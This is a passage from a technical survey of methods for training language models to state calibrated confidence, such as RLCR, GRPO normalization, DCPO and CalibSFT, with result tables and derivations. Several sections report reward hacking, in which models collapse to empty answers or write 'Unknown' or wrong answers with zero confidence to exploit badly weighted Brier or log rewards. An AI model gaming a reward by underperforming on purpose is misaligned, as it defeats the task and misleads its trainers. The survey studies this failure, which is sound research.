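| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness almost always stated a confidence above 0.9, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed most of this on HotpotQA, with nine fewer correct answers per 1,000, a difference within sampling error.

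On HotpotQA, the classifier's average Brier score was 0.22, close to RLCR's 0.21, so both systems would receive about 0.41 under RLCR's reward. RLCR did better on the other tasks, with a reward of 0.35 compared with 0.27 for the classifier system, and it needs only one model.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the RLCR model's confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 1. Results on single datasets can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because its confidence is always about 90%.

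Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking for an analysis. When the correctness-only model wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

Damani and colleagues also tried the two-stage approach, using the Brier score to train only the analysis and confidence of the correctness-only model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model behaved much like Steady, the invented model that gives every answer the same confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, and that learning both together may help. Rewarding Doubt also trained confidence alone and reached much higher AUROCs, but its models had not first been through this kind of correctness training.

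### Mathematics and the warm-up

Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. The model trained with RLCR got 72.7% of test problems right, compared with 72.9% for correctness-only training, and RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier matched that ECE and had a higher AUROC than RLCR (0.78 compared with 0.67).

The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. To improve them, the researchers added a supervised warm-up that trained the model to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This raised AUROC to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08, with accuracy at 72.2%.

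Outside mathematics, however, accuracy with the warm-up fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without it and 47.8% for the untrained model. Damani and colleagues first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget things. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this on non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit, and it provides little evidence about whether there is a trade-off between confidence and correctness.

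### Wrong answers on purpose

Damani and colleagues took the model trained only for correctness and continued training its whole response on the Brier score, without a reward for correctness. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score was perfect even though its accuracy had fallen to zero.

They also tested the log score, which in theory can favor deliberate errors even when combined with a reward for correctness. In a small prediction game, the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also write −1, which was always wrong. Under RLCR, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log score in place of the Brier score, it wrote −1 with zero confidence almost every time.

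On HotpotQA, the log version answered 59.5% of questions correctly and showed no sign of collapse. But every test question came with the evidence needed to answer it, so these were the questions where giving up had the least advantage.

Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate errors across a wider range of rewards and questions. They trained three models with roughly two to four billion parameters, and ran the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four datasets. They put all rewards that included a correctness term on the same scale, so differences in scale can't explain the results. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in percent, for different weights k on the Brier score, where k = 0 is correctness-only training and k = 1 is RLCR.

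| Questions | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Brier score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
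| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, an honest attempt increases expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above one half. On HotpotQA-Modified, where some questions lack relevant sources, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Late in training, models under hackable rewards sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which fits the selective pattern that theory predicts.

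BigMath is harder to explain, because k = 2 made almost no difference even though the model got only a third of the hard problems right. Some of the hacking may not show up in accuracy. If a model always solves a third of the problems and never solves the rest, it can give up on the rest without losing any correct answers. Accuracy falls only when the model gives up on questions it would sometimes have got right, and missing evidence probably creates many such questions.

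On DeepMath, k = 2 did more damage than the incentive can explain. An honest model with a 53% chance of being right on every easy question would earn an average reward of 0.53 − 2 × 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.03. It would earn more if its chances varied between questions and it knew them. Giving up on every question earns 0, so the model's final behaviour was not optimal even under a badly weighted reward.

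The log score gave similar results. With a weight of 1, accuracy fell to zero on DeepMath and to 2% on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions. Tan and colleagues also tried a weight of about 0.19, at which a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward only if the best answer has less than about a 0.5% chance of being right. With this weight, accuracy on every dataset was either higher than with correctness-only training or within 1.2 points of it.

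These results support the theoretical limit on the weight, since hacking occurred at k = 2 but not at k = 1. The tested weights are too far apart to show where hacking begins, and none lies between 0 and 1, the range in which developers are free to choose the weight under the theory.

### The Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath

The Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than RLCR does, satisfies every theoretical condition. On BigMath and both versions of HotpotQA, models trained with it had accuracy within 2.5 points of models trained only on correctness. On DeepMath, accuracy fell from 53% to 33% on easy questions and from 42% to 29% on hard ones.

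The theorem compares answers stated with honest confidence, but language models are usually overconfident when training begins. Suppose a model states 95% confidence whatever its real chance of being right. It can raise its reward by stating a lower number, but it may also gain by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. The table shows how accurate the model must be for its 95%-confidence answers to earn more on average than these deliberate errors. The last column gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on easy DeepMath questions.

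| Reward | Chance needed at 95% confidence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 36% | 53.2 |
| Log, weight 0.19 | 36% | 53.3 |
| RLCR | 48% | 51.1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 58% | 49.5 |
| Brier, k = 2 | 64% | 0.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 68% | 33.1 |
| Log, weight 1 | 76% | 0.0 |

Accuracy is high where an overconfident attempt still raises the expected reward at moderate odds of being correct, and low where it doesn't. The hybrid did better than k = 2, even though overconfident attempts need a higher chance of being correct to raise the expected reward under the hybrid. This makes sense if some responses reached honest confidence, because honest attempts always raise the expected reward under the hybrid.

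This can't be the whole explanation, because the hybrid kept nearly all of its accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, where many questions are at least as hard. Another possible explanation is that the hybrid rewards improvement less. Raising an honest model's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.10 to its expected reward, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.20 under correctness-only training. Whatever the cause, the hybrid's results show that a reward with the right optimum can still be a bad choice for training.

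### Shifts towards overconfidence and underconfidence

Tan and colleagues' Overconfidence and Underconfidence rewards are all strictly proper, so a model that stated its exact chance of being correct would give the same confidence under each. In practice, the trained models differed in calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. Correctness-only training left the models most overconfident. The bias generally shifted towards underconfidence as the reward changed from the Overconfidence family to RLCR, and then to the Underconfidence family and the hybrid.

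The trend appeared in all three models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had invalid formatting, which counted against accuracy. On BigMath, both RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated confidence.

The shift is in the direction one would expect if models can't control their stated confidence exactly and learn to err on the side with the smaller penalty. A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence could use a rule that penalizes overconfidence more, though this may reduce accuracy if the rule resembles the hybrid.

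### What RLCR costs in correct answers

Other groups have since trained models with RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, including Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC* and Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. Wu, Liu and colleagues arrived at the same reward function by averaging over risk thresholds. The table compares accuracy after correctness-only training and after RLCR, on questions similar to those in the training set.

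| Experiment | Model | Subject | Correctness only (%) | RLCR (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | −0.2 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7 | 61.3 | −0.4 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 | −0.9 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | −0.7 |
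| Wu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 36.1 | 39.5 | +3.4 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6 | 66.0 | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 | −7.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 30.8 | 28.2 | −2.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 25.5 | 21.0 | −4.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 30.7 | 30.4 | −0.2 |

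Most of these differences are small enough individually to be noise, but 11 of the 12 are losses. Yu and colleagues' figures are less reliable for this comparison because they scored RLCR on one answer per question and correctness-only training on an average of 16. Their models also had to answer without the source paragraphs, which explains the low accuracy. Overall, the evidence seems to fit a typical loss of about one percentage point in accuracy, with occasional larger losses, better than no loss at all. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

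The largest loss of accuracy, 7.4 points for Lee and Lee's Llama model, was probably a failure of training. The model's average Brier score improved only from 0.36 to 0.29, and its reward under RLCR's formula was about 0.23 after either kind of training. Under that formula, the improvement in Brier score roughly offset the lost accuracy.

All of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and their training questions have short answers that a program or another model can mark. Experiments of this kind can show that a reward is unsafe, since a collapse to zero accuracy on ordinary questions is a clear counterexample, but they can't show that k = 1 is safe for a much larger model. Damani and colleagues think that hacking depends on both the data and the size of the model. A more capable model might learn sooner that answering "Unknown" earns reward, but it would also have fewer questions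 on which giving up earns more than trying. There is even less evidence here about essays or advice, where an answer can be partly right. Tan and colleagues note that errors in marking may also affect the confidence a model learns to state.

### Averaging over risk thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues first tried prompts that told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. They varied t at random during training. The model refused about equally often whatever t was, and it refused some questions even at t = 0, where there is no penalty for a wrong answer. They attribute this to noisy training, which is plausible because the penalty for a mistake is 1 at t = 0.5 and 99 at t = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to this approach with RLEC, a method for training models to adjust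 their refusals to a target in the prompt.

Wu, Liu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds. Weighting every threshold equally gives the RLCR reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Training with the RLCR reward gave a smoothed ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.56 and 0.79 after correctness-only training. GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, solved 68% of the problems, compared with Qwen3-4B's 39.5%, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

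The version with a log reward, which puts more weight on extreme thresholds, got 36.4% of the BeyondAIME problems right, about the same as correctness-only training. Its AUROC was 0.85. As theory predicts for this reward, the model did not collapse.

The trained model did much worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 under the RLCR reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues compare this with the scores of larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 0.45. But their model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means its confidence was still far too high.

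They also tested the critic, a network that the training algorithm uses to predict each response's reward. On BeyondAIME, the critic was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an error of 0.06, but on SimpleQA its error was 0.67. Lee and Lee found a similar decline with a separate confidence estimator, whose AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.72 on mathematics to 0.51 on other tasks. Like Damani and colleagues' classifier, both predictors worked well on familiar questions but lost much of their advantage elsewhere.

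### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee ask the model to state its confidence in its answer, a, and in its reasoning, r. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right and λ₂r² if it is wrong. They aim to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered 56.5% of mathematics problems correctly with an ECE of 0.18, compared with 54.8% and 0.22 for RLCR. On other tasks, its ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. For the Llama model, the new reward recovered more than half of the accuracy that RLCR had lost on mathematics.

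However, this reward is no longer proper for the answer confidence. Suppose both weights equal λ and the answer has probability p of being right. For any given a, the best r is pa, because that balances the two penalties. Substituting this into the expected reward gives

2pa − a²[1 + λp(1 − p)],

which is highest at

a = p / [1 + λp(1 − p)].

With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the model earns the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.63. This encourages the model to understate its confidence, but not to make deliberate errors, because the reward still favours the answer most likely to be right.

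This incentive to understate may be part of why the method works, since RLCR models are still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks and understatement offsets some of the excess. But it would worsen the calibration of a model that was already well calibrated. With only one of the two extra penalties, the best answer confidence is p again. Lee and Lee measured an ECE of 0.15 on other tasks using only the penalty on wrong answers, slightly better than with both, so understatement can't account for all of the improvement. They also found that strengthening the penalties did not always improve calibration.

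### Several answers at once

A doctor with incomplete information may need several possible diagnoses instead of one. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B to give several different answers in one response, each with a confidence. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each.

The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the confidences. In a list of three, averaging gives each answer's Brier score 1/3 the weight of its correctness. This weight is well within the theoretical limit, and the best list consists of the three answers most likely to be right.

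The table shows the average number of correct answers per list, with and without the Brier score in the reward.

| Task | Correctness only | With the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA with missing evidence | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Short programs | 1.35 | 1.38 |

At this weight, scoring confidence had almost no effect on correctness. Asking for a list of answers had a larger effect. On medical diagnosis, three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR included 0.65 correct diagnoses on average, because the model often repeated itself. But that model's single answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 43% for the first answer from the model trained to give lists. On programming, the lists had both more correct answers and a more accurate first answer.

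### Rewarding agreement between answers

Yu and colleagues question whether models should state a number. They trained a Llama model with RLCR and found that its stated confidence varied between responses that gave the same answer in different words. They instead measure confidence by sampling 16 answers and checking how many agree in meaning.

During training, the model writes eight responses to each question. Each response earns 1 if it is correct, plus a weighted bonus. The bonus is the share of the other responses that agree with it if it is correct, or disagree with it if it is wrong. This equals one minus the absolute difference between agreement and correctness, so the bonus is a form of the absolute-value score and likewise favors extremes.

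It can also reward deliberate errors. If the bonus has weight λ, eight copies of an answer earn 1 + λ each when the answer is right and nothing when it is wrong, so they earn (1 + λ)p each on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Eight different wrong answers earn λ each. With λ = 1, giving different wrong answers therefore earns more on average than repeating the best answer whenever p is below one half.

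Yu and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Keeping λ constant or increasing it steadily gave nearly the same final expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, between 0.115 and 0.125 for all three schedules. When they trained Llama on the bonus alone, its accuracy fell from 19% to about 3%.

Training with both parts of the reward gave a lower average ECE over four datasets than RLCR did for all three models. Llama's average was 0.11, compared with 0.16 under RLCR, but this method used 16 answers per question in the comparison and RLCR used only one. Average accuracy was within two points of correctness-only training. The accuracy gap was larger on the questions used for training, where Llama reached 27%, compared with 31% under correctness-only training.

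## Why trained models miss the confidence that theory predicts

RLCR's expected reward is highest when a model gives its best available answer with honest confidence, yet models trained with it stayed overconfident on unfamiliar questions. A proper scoring rule determines which response earns the highest expected reward, but not whether training produces that response. The failure could come from the rule, if its expected reward is highest for a stated confidence that differs from the model's actual confidence; from the algorithm, if its updates don't follow the expected reward; or from the model, if it never tries the right number or can't tell which of its answers are doubtful. Several studies have tried to separate these causes by changing one part of training at a time.

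### Dividing by the spread

GRPO subtracts a group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which keeps updates similar in size whether the rewards are far apart or close together. When the outcome depends on chance, this division can change which stated probability gets the most reward.

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Half the responses in a group give a probability of 0.7, the other half give 0.9, and all their rewards depend on one outcome.

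| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 0.7, minus the average | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.9, minus the average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| 0.7, after the division | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| 0.9, after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the average reward still favors the honest answer of 0.7, but then dividing by the standard deviation favors 0.9. The division shrinks the large penalty for 0.9 when the event doesn't happen to the same size as its small advantage when the event happens. Only the order of the two rewards then matters, and 0.9 gets the higher reward 70% of the time.

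The same thing happens whenever the stated probabilities lie close together. Near a probability x, the Brier reward rises with slope 2(1 − x) if the event happens and falls with slope 2x if it doesn't. The standard deviation is proportional to the slope in each case, so the division turns the slopes into +1 and −1, up to a common factor. If the event's real chance is p, the expected slope is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

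This is the slope of the absolute-value score with its sign reversed, so it rewards false certainty. The log score gives the same result. The division discards the sizes of the differences, and those sizes make these scores proper.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this with a log-score reward. They invented 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes", and trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. Neither PPO, which Rewarding Doubt used, nor a similar algorithm called RLOO divides by the group's spread. AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate "yes" from "no".

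| Algorithm | Invented questions, ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

On the invented questions, models trained with ordinary GRPO learned to state the highest available probability when the true chance was above one half and the lowest when it was below. Accuracy was almost the same under every algorithm, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec also varied GRPO's limit on the size of each update, but this made almost no difference.

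In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it to search the news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of a question's possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731. With a Brier reward, the trained model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With a log reward, the scores were 0.779 and 0.687. Training with the division therefore made the forecasts worse.

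About half of the gap under the Brier reward comes from badly formatted forecasts, which receive the worst possible score. Without them, the figures are roughly 0.71 and 0.67. Excluding them hardly changes the gap under the log reward.

Ye and colleagues also derive the division's effect for more than two outcomes. In a large group, it is equivalent to dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the two-outcome example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is about 1.9, so the model is updated as if the event had a 0.90 chance. With more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes, though in their runs it made forecasts too sharp.

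It is less clear how much this affects models that state confidence in their own answers, because a group can then contain both right and wrong answers, whose rewards are all divided by the same standard deviation. But if a model gives the same answer in every response, the whole group is right or wrong together. Suppose a model does this on ten trivia questions that it can't distinguish by difficulty, and gets seven right. The calculation in the table then applies, and the model learns to state a confidence above 0.7. Dropping the division by the standard deviation fixes this fault in the algorithm.

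### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, attribute the mismatch to training models for both accuracy and calibration with a single reward. They claim that when a model is overconfident, the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict.

Their argument concerns a model's average confidence over all the responses it might write to one question. Suppose right responses tend to state higher confidence than wrong ones. An update that makes right responses more likely then also raises the average confidence, which was already too high. In their proof, the alignment between the two gradients is

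−(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(correctness, confidence).

The slope is positive for an overconfident model and they assume that the covariance is positive, so the product is negative.

The calibration loss compares average confidence with accuracy, but the proof holds accuracy fixed when it differentiates that loss, so it leaves out the effect of changes in accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with a confidence of 0.9, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.8. Average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.50, so the gap is 0.35. If the share of right responses rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap falls to 0.26, so the model is better calibrated because it is more accurate.

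This holds generally when the loss is the squared gap. Let p be the accuracy, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average confidence of right and wrong responses. With the missing term included, the alignment is

2 × gap × p(1 − p) × [1 − (m₁ − m₀)].

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because m₁ − m₀ can't exceed 1. The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe arises only if training treats accuracy as a fixed target.

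RLCR scores each response separately, and there too the Brier penalty helps accuracy when a model is overconfident. In the example, a right response loses 0.01 and a wrong one loses 0.64. The penalty works against accuracy only at low confidence. At a confidence of 0.3, a right response loses 0.49 and a wrong one loses 0.09, but the reward of 1 for being correct more than makes up the difference, as the best-effort condition requires.

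Even a real conflict between gradients would be compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best response, not how training reaches it. Two objectives can have conflicting gradients at some stage of training even if the same final behaviour is best for both.

I think a more convincing explanation for the lost accuracy is that GRPO applies one reward to everything in a response. Under RLCR, two right answers with confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 receive rewards of 0.84 and 0.99, so training reinforces the second response's reasoning more strongly, even if the first response's reasoning was just as good. This difference adds noise to the training signal about how to solve problems.

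### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues remove this interference with a method called DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness applies only to the text before the marker, and the reward for confidence applies only to the number after it, though the same weights produce both.

The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the share of right answers in the group and this answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Including the group's share makes the target less noisy.

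Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not proper. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time but can't tell which of its responses are right. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. The expected difference between the model's stated confidence and the target is 0.21 if it states its actual accuracy, 0.7, but only 0.15 if it states 0.85. In general, a model that is right with probability p does best to state (1 + p)/2 if p is above one half, and p/2 if p is below it.

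The exaggeration is always less than 0.25, so it is milder than under the plain absolute-value score. But the rule itself causes it, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Squaring the difference would remove it, because the average target in the example is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives honest average confidence under a strictly proper rule, but the rule they train with is not strictly proper.

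Two other groups have compared the same methods. Wang and colleagues did so in their study of how models' initial confidence affects training, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran each method three times with different random seeds. All results in the table are for Qwen3-8B, and each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Experiment | Subject | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
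|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 57.4, 0.37 | 56.5, 0.14 | 60.8, 0.13 |
| Ma and colleagues | Programming | 51.4, 0.29 | 48.2, 0.19 | 51.5, 0.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 64.2, 0.32 | 65.3, 0.14 | 64.7, 0.12 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | 70.6, 0.20 | 68.2, 0.16 | 72.2, 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming | 58.1, 0.18 | 55.3, 0.08 | 57.6, 0.15 |

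DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in four of the five comparisons. Ma and colleagues found a similar difference with the larger Qwen3-14B. Its average accuracy in mathematics was 64.3% after correctness-only training, 59.8% after RLCR and 64.5% after DCPO. Separate rewards therefore seem to protect accuracy, although Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy to prevent. The evidence on calibration is mixed. In the runs by Fan and colleagues, DCPO's confidence was worse calibrated than RLCR's in both subjects.

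The first row needs care because the correctness-only model got 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, but 60.4% when it only had to answer. Most of RLCR's apparent shortfall from 60.4% could come from this difference in prompts.

Ma and colleagues also trained a version of DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.26. This is good evidence that separation helps DCPO, but weaker evidence about RLCR, because the version without separation applied an improper confidence reward to the whole response.

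Part of DCPO's advantage came from the smoother target. When Ma and colleagues kept the separation but used only each answer's correctness as the target, accuracy was 58.7% and update sizes fluctuated more during training. With only the group's share of correct answers as the target, accuracy was 60.5%, but ECE rose to 0.21.

### A narrow starting range

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the model produces. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of confidences a model states before this training its "confidence prior". They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses and clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

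Numbers that a model rarely states get little reinforcement, so this narrow range tends to persist. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few different numbers per question. It lowered its average confidence mostly by shifting between values it already used. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

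They also prove a lower bound on how much this worsens the expected score. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right and the model never states a number within 0.4 of that. Its expected Brier score is then at least 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4² = 0.37, compared with 0.21 if it stated 0.3.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The untrained model answers each question 50 times.
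2. Each response gets a target confidence, half from the question's success rate and half from whether that response is right. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.80 for a right response and 0.30 for a wrong one.
3. The target replaces the confidence that the model originally wrote.
4. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions always right or always wrong.
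5. The model learns to write the target confidence for every response, but learns to imitate the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

The average target for the question is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is the model's actual success rate on it. Wang and colleagues prove that replacing correctness with this target leaves the best confidence for a question unchanged under any strictly proper rule. But the proof treats all responses to a question alike. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time but has good reason to give one response a 0.9 chance of being correct, the average target for that response is only about 0.75. Fan and colleagues prove that mixed targets pull confidence towards the question's average in this way. The balancing in step 4 also changes the mix of responses assumed in the proof by Wang and colleagues.

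These compromises matter less in a preparatory stage, because reinforcement learning with a proper rule can correct them afterwards. The table shows the effect of adding CalibSFT before each of five methods. CoCA and C3RL also train correctness and confidence together. "General" is an average over eight sets of questions outside mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics, ECE | AUROC | General, ECE | AUROC |
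|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Accuracy also rose, by an average of 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.5 points elsewhere. Since the rewards and algorithms did not change, the improvement must come from the model's starting point. But CalibSFT both widens the range of numbers a model states and teaches it roughly when to use them. This comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

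Writing confidence as text adds a further limitation. If the number a model writes varies at random around its average, its expected Brier score rises by the variance. A model can avoid this by always writing the same number in the same situation, but in practice it also writes the same few numbers in different situations. Fan and colleagues replaced the number written by already trained models with an average over the digits each model might have written. In mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 for the correctness-only model and from 0.83 to 0.85 for RLCR. The models evidently had information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the numbers they wrote. RLCR's ECE stayed at about 0.16, so its averaged numbers ranked answers better but were no better calibrated.

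Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, uses the relative probability of two reserved tokens as the confidence instead of sampling a number. It directly reduces the squared error of this confidence during training, much as ConfTuner does with number tokens. In mathematics, CREDO gave users 372 different cut-offs for accepting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. When the researchers trained on programming and tested on mathematics, CREDO's ECE was 0.12 and RLCR's was 0.17.

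### Errors in marking

All these rewards also depend on accurate marking. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which a model with about a billion parameters trained on school mathematics with some verdicts randomly reversed. After 60 steps, accuracy on separate questions was 51.7% with an exact checker and 51.6% with 10% of verdicts reversed. With 30% reversed, it was 48.1% in one run and 50.1% in another.

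Those figures are for accuracy, and confidence should be more sensitive. If a checker reverses a fraction e of its verdicts, an answer with probability p of being right has probability

e + (1 − 2e)p

of being marked right. For e below one half, this still rises with p, so the best answer remains the best choice. But a proper rule now rewards the model for stating the chance of being marked right. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the best confidence is 0.86 for an answer with a 0.95 chance of being right, and 0.14 for one with a 0.05 chance.

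Real checkers may also make systematic mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) therefore supplements controlled corruption in its programming experiments by replacing the program that runs the tests with a language model that predicts whether the code would pass. If such a checker regularly accepted one kind of faulty program, its wrong marks would cause a proper rule to teach high confidence in those programs, even if the rule and the algorithm both worked as designed.

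### What the model can't distinguish

Even with CalibSFT, RLCR's ECE was twice as high on general questions as on mathematics, and its AUROC was 0.71 on general questions compared with 0.86 on mathematics. The reward, algorithm and starting point were the same for both, so the difference must come from how well the model can predict its own errors on each kind of question. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning shows the same weakness, since it raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80 on mathematics but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.61 on general questions.

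A model can be miscalibrated on users' questions even if training worked perfectly. Suppose half of its training questions are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance, but the model can't tell them apart. Its best confidence under any strictly proper scoring rule is 0.6 for every answer, which gives an ECE of zero on the training questions. If a user later asks only hard questions, the model still states 0.6 but is right 30% of the time.

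## What is observed in released models

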